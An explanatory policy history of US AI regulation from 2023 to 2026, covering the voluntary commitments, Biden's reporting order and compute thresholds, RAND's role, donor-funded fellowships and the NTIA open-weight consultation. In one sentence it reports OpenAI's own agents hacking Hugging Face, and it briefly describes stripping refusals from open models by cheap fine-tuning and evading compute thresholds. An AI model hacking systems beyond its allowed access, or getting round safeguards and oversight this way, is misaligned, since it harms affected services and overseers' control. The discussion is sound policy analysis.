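According to the fact sheet, seven companies (the four from the May meeting plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection) had made eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to test their models, partly with outside experts, and to share information about dangers with each other and with governments. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns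 in training and are enough for a thief to run it, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so they added no duties for models that companies were already selling. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the original wording, a company that never caught up with the leaders would have had no covered models.

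The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. But the commitments set no penalties. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments also didn't specify who would audit the models or hold the companies to account.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the signatories had done, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024 and brought the total to 16. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent overall but only 17 percent on protecting model weights,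 where 11 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have guarded their models, because a company got no points for security arrangements it kept secret, perhaps for good reason. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the leading companies may already have been doing much of what they promised.

### The duty to report

The July fact sheet also said the White House was preparing an executive order. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and part of it turned the companies' promises into a legal duty. The commitments had listed five areas for particular attention in testing. Four of them reappear, in similar words, among the test results the order required companies to report.

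| Area for testing in the July commitments | Test results to report under the October order |
|---|---|
| How systems can "lower barriers to entry" for making or using weapons | "Lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
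| A model's capacity to copy itself | Self-replication or propagation |
| Bias and discrimination | Not on this list, though the order covers discrimination elsewhere |

The later duty resembles the July list too closely to be a coincidence, so whoever shaped the list also shaped the duty. The published documents don't show which items came from the companies and which from officials.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that, among other things, lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using this power on AI developers.

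The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

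The order used amounts of computing as a trigger because nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

| What the company had | When it had to report |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | Training used more than 10²³ operations |
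| A computing cluster | The machines were in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because these models are usually much smaller than chatbots. A model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations might still help to design a dangerous virus.

A developer had to report its current and planned training and how it was protecting that work from attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were secured. It had to share test results and anything it had done to make the model safer. The owner of a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

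The order was much weaker than the licensing that Altman, Bengio and others had recommended to the Senate. Until NIST published guidance on testing, companies had to share the results of any relevant tests they had conducted, so a company that had run none had no results to share. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and Biden probably couldn't have required it without Congress. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that an approval scheme for AI models would need a new statute, partly because courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance.

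The order also created formal roles for outside experts. It told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with members from companies, universities and government, to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The department was to create the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets it exempt a committee from the usual rules on open meetings. It also had to consult AI companies, academics and independent testers about weapons risks and recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the relevant models. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Other parts of the order led to the government's AI testing centre and a public consultation on open-weight models.

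### What the numbers mean

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total used in training:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training it also calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

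The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 38 percent of the threshold. To cross it with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 did exceed the European Union's lower threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations.

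A cluster at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, if it ran at full capacity. Real training runs might achieve 40 percent of capacity, which would stretch the time to about a month. At full capacity, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes. Such a cluster would have been enormous in 2023. It would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip that year, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training.

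### Where the threshold came from

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, proposed something very similar before the White House met the company chiefs. In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 April 2023, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He repeated the request for reports on 22 June, at a hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and gave as examples more than 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁶ operations and 100 billion parameters.

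*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, also gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold a regulator could use. The group, who worked at universities, policy organisations and AI companies, including OpenAI, wanted the government to set safety standards for frontier models and require developers to report on them. The paper came out after Matheny's June testimony, so he can't have taken the number from it, though he and the group may have picked it up from the same discussions.

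The threshold number isn't very distinctive. Anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next generation would have looked for a round number a little above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023. The July commitments made the same distinction without a number, by covering only models more powerful than any yet released.

Matheny's legal proposal is better evidence, because the government had other ways to put pressure on developers. In July, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, recommended that the government make good safety practices a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies (CNAS 2023). The order instead used the law Matheny had named to collect reports on the three things he had listed, and it adopted his compute threshold for training.

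The White House adopted only some of Matheny's proposals. The order's cluster threshold was about a hundred times the capacity of a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, which would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Matheny had also asked for risk assessments before training and safety tests before release, but the reporting duty required neither.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. According to his summary, a senior RAND information scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said that RAND had helped draft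 it. A RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

The article also raised questions about RAND's funding. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. The foundation's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was also one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, which the order would cover.

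The order's reporting duty fell only on the largest developers and spared their smaller rivals, at least until cheaper computing brought them over the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Cruz's conclusion that the order protected established AI companies. The duty concerned weapons, hacking and security, and gave the government no power over what anyone could say, though Cruz treated the order as a plan to censor speech. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

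The Washington Examiner's documents help explain RAND's access. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and, while there, brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan had been his colleague at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

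The evidence that RAND influenced the reporting duty is strong. Months earlier, Matheny had publicly proposed its legal basis, what it would cover and its main threshold. RAND also admitted to a role even though Politico was presenting it as a scandal, which gave RAND reason to play it down. It's harder to say what the order would have looked like without RAND. Companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models and share information. The White House also knew the Defense Production Act well, having used it in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula. Officials would probably have asked for some kind of disclosure anyway. RAND's advice is most likely to have affected whether disclosure was compulsory and which models it covered.

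Cruz's strongest-sounding claim is weaker evidence than it seems. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND research director, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott's first recommendation, in the testimony published by RAND, did concern large computing clusters. But the White House had been working on the order for at least two months when he testified, perhaps already with RAND's help, so Alstott may have been recommending what he knew was in the draft.

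### Is computing a good measure of risk?

Because developers can estimate computing in advance, a compute threshold lets the government ask about a model's security before training starts. If the government waits to test a finished model, someone may steal the weights before it finds a dangerous ability. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies make. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares this with nuclear risk, where governments monitor uranium enrichment. A high threshold also exempts almost everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

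How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor guide to risk and says that a rule restricting a model's release would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. But it sees little harm in asking developers to register large models, and argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate models well. This is a good defence of Biden's order against the complaint that it would catch harmless models, since their developers would only have had to do some paperwork. The argument doesn't help if the order missed dangerous models, because the government would never have heard about them.

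Developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing through better data, model designs and training methods. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶ operations would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold would miss it. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that a threshold above the level of the leading models misses any current model that is already dangerous, while one below it may burden developers unnecessarily. It recommends using computing as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

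Training compute also determines less of a model's ability than it did in 2023. Developers have learned to improve a model's answers by using more computing each time it answers, for example by having it reason at length or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. This extra computing does not count towards a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that the technique could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing per answer.

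That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also noted that the gains level off, so a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computing per answer, although developers were quickly raising the limit. Biden's order partly covered the gap by separately requiring companies to report computing clusters, since running a model this way at scale takes a lot of chips. But they had to report only a cluster's location and computing power, so officials would learn little about the models running on it.

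The threshold was also hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the American nor the European system had an independent technical way to check the figures companies reported. A developer could also stay under the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or try to hide a run by splitting it between sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that splitting is easier with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that developers now use heavily, because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

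*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's government, treats thresholds as a practical compromise between what regulators want to know and what they can measure. By that standard, 10²⁶ operations was a sensible trigger for reports in 2023, when developers mostly got better models by training bigger ones. By 2026, it had become much easier to build a dangerous model below the threshold.

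### The 2024 reporting rule

Commerce began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. On 11 September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule that would require regular reports. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public 30 days to comment.

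Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

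The bureau kept the main threshold and moved biological models to a separate survey. It raised the minimum network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies would be about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The bureau said the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mainly concerned future models.

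The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for views on the thresholds, how often companies should report, and how to store the sensitive information they submitted. Hodan Omaar, who had doubted the danger of AGI at Schumer's eighth forum, responded on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

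Republicans in Congress had been attacking the order's legal basis since the previous year. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had used it on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Representative Jay Obernolte of California told the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that the Act was meant for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. The exchange appears in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that shared his view.

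Obernolte's point about wartime is weak, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to other countries, and doesn't require a war. His point about the supply chain is better. The bureau answered in the proposed rule that makers of weapons, intelligence equipment and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, it said, who was building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. In its view, the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use them to make weapons, which is why the bureau requested the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The argument is plausible, but it would justify collecting information from almost any industry whose products the military might buy.

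No court settled the matter. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately stopped work on the requirements for developers. Commerce never issued a final rule, so it never had to respond to the comments.

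In January 2025, the outgoing administration also used the threshold to restrict exports of model weights, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule too. The voluntary commitments of 2023 survived the order's revocation, as Wang and colleagues note, because they were the companies' own promises and not part of the order. The president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act also survived, because Congress had granted it and Commerce held it through a 2012 executive order that Trump didn't revoke.

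## Fellowships that place AI specialists in federal offices

While RAND was sending draft text to the White House, private donors were paying the salaries of other AI specialists who worked inside Senate offices and federal agencies. These specialists came through fellowships, which lend an expert to an office for a year or two. Politico reported in October 2023 that one foundation was paying for more than a dozen fellows, and critics have argued ever since about what the money bought. It is fairly easy to find out who paid the fellows and where they worked, but much harder to determine what they changed.

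### Why offices borrow experts

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974. The office wrote long public studies for committees under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own budget, stopped funding it. The office then had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by restoring its funding.

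Irwin (2026) reported in October that no House member appeared to have an aide in their own office who worked only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire one. In other offices, one person handles AI along with several other subjects. Members' offices get most of their technical knowledge from briefings by committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. Moran doesn't sit on the main committees for AI bills, so he has less access to those specialists.

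Agencies can hire specialists as ordinary employees, but companies pay much more. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the foundation at the centre of the dispute over fellowships.

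The former Office of Technology Assessment answered to both parties and published its work. Fellows are a poor substitute in that respect, since each answers to one member or agency and mostly writes in private. But a fellow can read an amendment the night before a vote, which the office could not do because it took a year to complete a study.

### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known fellowship for AI specialists. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for people starting in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Fellows spend January to March in part-time remote training on how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May they approach possible hosts, while Horizon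 makes introductions and helps them practice for interviews. Most get more than one offer, and they usually start full-time work in the summer.

Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a tier it added for 2027. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The others can choose Congress, an executive agency or a think tank, usually for 12 months with a possible second term. Some work at a think tank and in government. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch.

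The host office supervises the fellow and assigns the work. In a congressional office, a fellow can meet with companies and advocates, write memos, suggest questions for hearings and draft letters. A fellow can also work out what a bill should do. The chamber's legislative lawyers usually write the statutory text, and the member decides whether to introduce the bill.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets executive agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits. It also covers parts of the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives. Those offices take fellows under the rules of each chamber, though press accounts usually say that the Act lets nonprofits pay for fellows in both Congress and the executive branch. Anyone who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year on an outside salary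 must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit their sponsors, except by adding to the fellows' own knowledge.

In the executive branch, conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from working on matters that would affect their outside employer's finances. For a Horizon fellow, that employer is Horizon, which is unlikely to gain or lose money from a rule on AI models. The law does not cover a foundation that funded Horizon, or companies in which the foundation's donors have invested. Most of the criticism of Horizon concerns this gap.

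### Horizon and its funder

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor before he helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that CSET had found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy, and that few programmes could train them. Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the class of 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

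Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also gave to Horizon through another of their foundations, Good Ventures. It donated $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year. Horizon has other donors, and fundsforNGOs, a grant directory, reports that it accepts no government or corporate money.

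By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows full-time and was preparing 35 more, its largest group yet. By November 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments, and think tanks ranging from RAND to the conservative Heritage Foundation. In July 2026 Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which, according to Opportunity Desk, places experienced people in executive offices as soon as possible to work on AI security.

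Horizon is a small part of what its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports. The foundation has given away about $7 billion since it began, much of it for global health and animal welfare. In AI, it has funded people at several stages of policymaking. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and in November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI called in Redwood after its own agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. The foundation has also funded RAND, so a senator could read a CSET study, hear a RAND witness and ask a Horizon fellow for a second opinion without realising that the same couple had helped to pay for all three. The three might still disagree, but they would be less independent of each other than they looked.

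Berger told Smith that philanthropy should build expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators could later hire the people it had supported. He was talking about technical research, but his argument applies equally well to fellowships. He was also openly saying that the foundation wants to influence who will be available to write the rules.

The foundation's money may soon be more closely tied to AI companies. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, who will have far more to give if the company sells shares to the public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would then cut the budget for outside scrutiny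 of AI. Congressional fellows could also be helping to write laws that change the value of the shares that paid for their fellowships.

### Other fellowships

Several other programmes bring technical people into policy, but some of them never place anyone in government.

| Programme | Where fellows work | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Congress, executive agencies and think tanks | More than 80 placed by early 2026 |
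| TechCongress | Congress | 130 placed by the end of 2025 |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Mostly executive agencies and Congress | Thousands since 1973, in every field of science |
| Federation of American Scientists (FAS) | At FAS, outside government | More than 3,700 applicants in 2026 |
| GovAI summer fellowship | On a research project in Washington, outside government | Three months |

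TechCongress covers technology generally, and its 2026 fellows work on subjects that include AI, privacy, export controls and energy, according to its *Where They're Serving* (2026). Thirty of its first 130 fellows became full-time congressional staff, and its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) announced five more. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, but that figure isn't comparable because it can include think tank jobs.

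The AAAS programme is much older and recruits scientists and engineers, mostly with doctorates. It has faced the same complaint as Horizon, but about donations from the AI companies themselves. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in Congress.

Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) write policy proposals and try to persuade officials to adopt them. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal on Trump's June 2026 order, under which the National Security Agency helps set the classified tests for frontier models and decides which models meet them. The proposal would have federally funded research centres run the tests, at a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and leave the final decision with the agency. FAS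 fellows have less access than someone working in a Senate office, but their work is easier to trace because anyone can compare a proposal with the text an agency adopts. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* likewise offers research and contacts but no government post.

### The 2023 dispute

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's investigation days after it appeared. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's partners in the Insight Forums, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

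Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It also described them as "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules that would bind companies sooner. The idea that the fellows were steering their offices toward long-term risks was an inference from their funder's views. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly", although the programme's first class had served as Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellows.

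Zwetsloot answered the critics in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts chose the work. He said Horizon would refuse money from any donor who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. On fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of what they had seen there.

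This is a good answer to the charge that donors were giving fellows instructions, for which nobody has produced evidence. It is a weaker answer to concerns about who becomes a fellow. Paying for dozens of AI and biosecurity specialists, and no comparable number of specialists in labour law or civil rights, affects which problems an office has the staff to work on, even if donors who think advanced AI is dangerous never ask for a particular law. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, but people worried about AI may be more likely to apply. However, the Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation.

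The critics Politico cited had feared that the fellows would delay regulation of AI companies, but in 2024 Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows in the Biden administration were using regulation to advance the large companies' "anti-competitive agenda." He made this argument in letters to federal agencies, which the Washington Examiner later described. Both Cruz and the earlier critics assumed that the fellows were effective, but neither gave an example of a decision that a Horizon fellow had changed.

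### Scrutiny in 2025 and 2026

The Washington Examiner covered Horizon again in November 2025, quoting Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Stretton said the AI industry was inserting staffers into Congress to write laws about itself, which he called a conflict of interest. His complaint fits the AAAS fellows better, since Horizon says it takes no corporate money. The overlap between Moskovitz's giving and his stake in Anthropic was a sounder reason for concern. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts entirely directed the fellows' work.

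Trump officials have attacked effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding. It began as an effort to find out which charities do the most good per dollar, and many of its followers now work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by Moskovitz and others. In September 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation. A 2026 recruitment notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service lists the Defense Department among past fellowship hosts.

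### Do fellows shift policy?

The best evidence of influence on policy would be a fellow's dated memo proposing something the office had not supported before, followed by a bill or rule that contained it. No such memo from a Horizon fellow is public, but researchers can compare offices that had fellows with offices that didn't.

The Senate offices of 2023 allow a rough test of whether fellows pushed their senators towards strong measures against catastrophe. Three of the four members of Schumer's group had fellows, but the group's roadmap contained no such measures. Blumenthal also had a fellow and did propose licences, but his partner Josh Hawley, who is not among the hosts Lazzaro lists, backed the same framework. The senators' own views explain this pattern better than the fellows do. The sample is tiny, though, and it can't rule out that a fellow affected the details or kept a weak paragraph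 from being weaker.

The Washington Examiner's most suggestive case of a fellow influencing legislation involves Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made makers of advanced chips serve American customers before foreign ones. The Senate put it in its annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Banks had served on the House select committee on China before he reached the Senate, so he hardly needed a fellow to interest him in the subject, but he may have needed one to turn that interest into a workable bill. Fellows probably matter most in offices that already want to act but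 have nobody with the time or knowledge to do it.

Sponsors' accounts of their fellows offer some support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credits her with "supporting export controls". She and another fellow, who had studied export controls at the Commerce Department, both received offers to stay in government. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* credits two of its former fellows with work on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear energy. Sponsors have a motive to overstate what their fellows achieved, though criticism of Horizon also gives it a reason to understate this.

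The clearest case of a borrowed specialist who affected policy is Ben Buchanan, who was never a Horizon fellow. He came to the Biden White House from CSET under the 1970 Act, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the administration's limits on chip exports to China. As a senior adviser, he had direct access to decision-makers, which few fellows have. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

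Those payment details are public because the Washington Examiner requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress exempted itself from that law, so nobody can use it to get a fellow's memos from a Senate office. Agencies must answer requests, but they can withhold drafts and internal advice, which are the records most likely to show whether a fellow changed a decision.

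## The 2024 request for comment on open-weight models

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It received 332 comments. In July it advised the president to monitor the models' risks but not to restrict them yet. Anyone can read the comments and compare them with NTIA's advice, whereas a fellow's advice to a senator usually stays private. The comments gave NTIA many of its arguments but probably didn't change its conclusion.

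### From the order to the report

Biden's October 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to send the president a report with recommendations. The order assigned the work to the head of NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and deals mostly with broadband and radio spectrum. NTIA had no power to regulate AI developers.

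NTIA posted its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February and published it in the Federal Register five days later. The public had 30 days, until 27 March, to respond to more than 40 questions. NTIA asked whether anybody could "regain control over" weights that were already public, and whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was "a useful metric" in the long term. It also asked how the risks of open models "compare to those associated with closed models", whose developers keep the weights private.

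Commenters could answer as many questions as they liked and raise other issues. NTIA told them to leave out confidential information because it would generally post comments unchanged. Publishing the comments made the process transparent but discouraged people from submitting some useful evidence. For example, a company whose private tests showed that its model could help someone make a weapon was unlikely to put the results in a public docket.

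The respondents included AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, trade associations, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, civil liberties groups, universities and individuals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's computer systems, responded in May, after the deadline. NTIA also held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July.

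### The case for caution

A closed model's users send their requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the developer can't see what they do. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and advocacy groups, told NTIA that releasing weights is irreversible and that monitoring a model afterwards is difficult.

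OpenAI gave the example of how it and Microsoft had found and cut off hackers linked to foreign governments, who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyber attacks. OpenAI said this would have been impossible had it released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA correctly pointed out that the case also shows that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available, but OpenAI's point was that it had caught the hackers.

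The other worry was that users can remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing. Anthony Barrett, a risk analyst, told NTIA that this was relatively easy. The agency cited research showing that it cost less than $200 for one version of Meta's Llama 2. Barrett wanted developers to release models in stages and publish the weights only after a period of restricted use had revealed no substantial harm.

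Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may not help for long either, because outsiders can add it later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on something the developer had left out, the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect people. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and doctors use them to deliver gene therapy.

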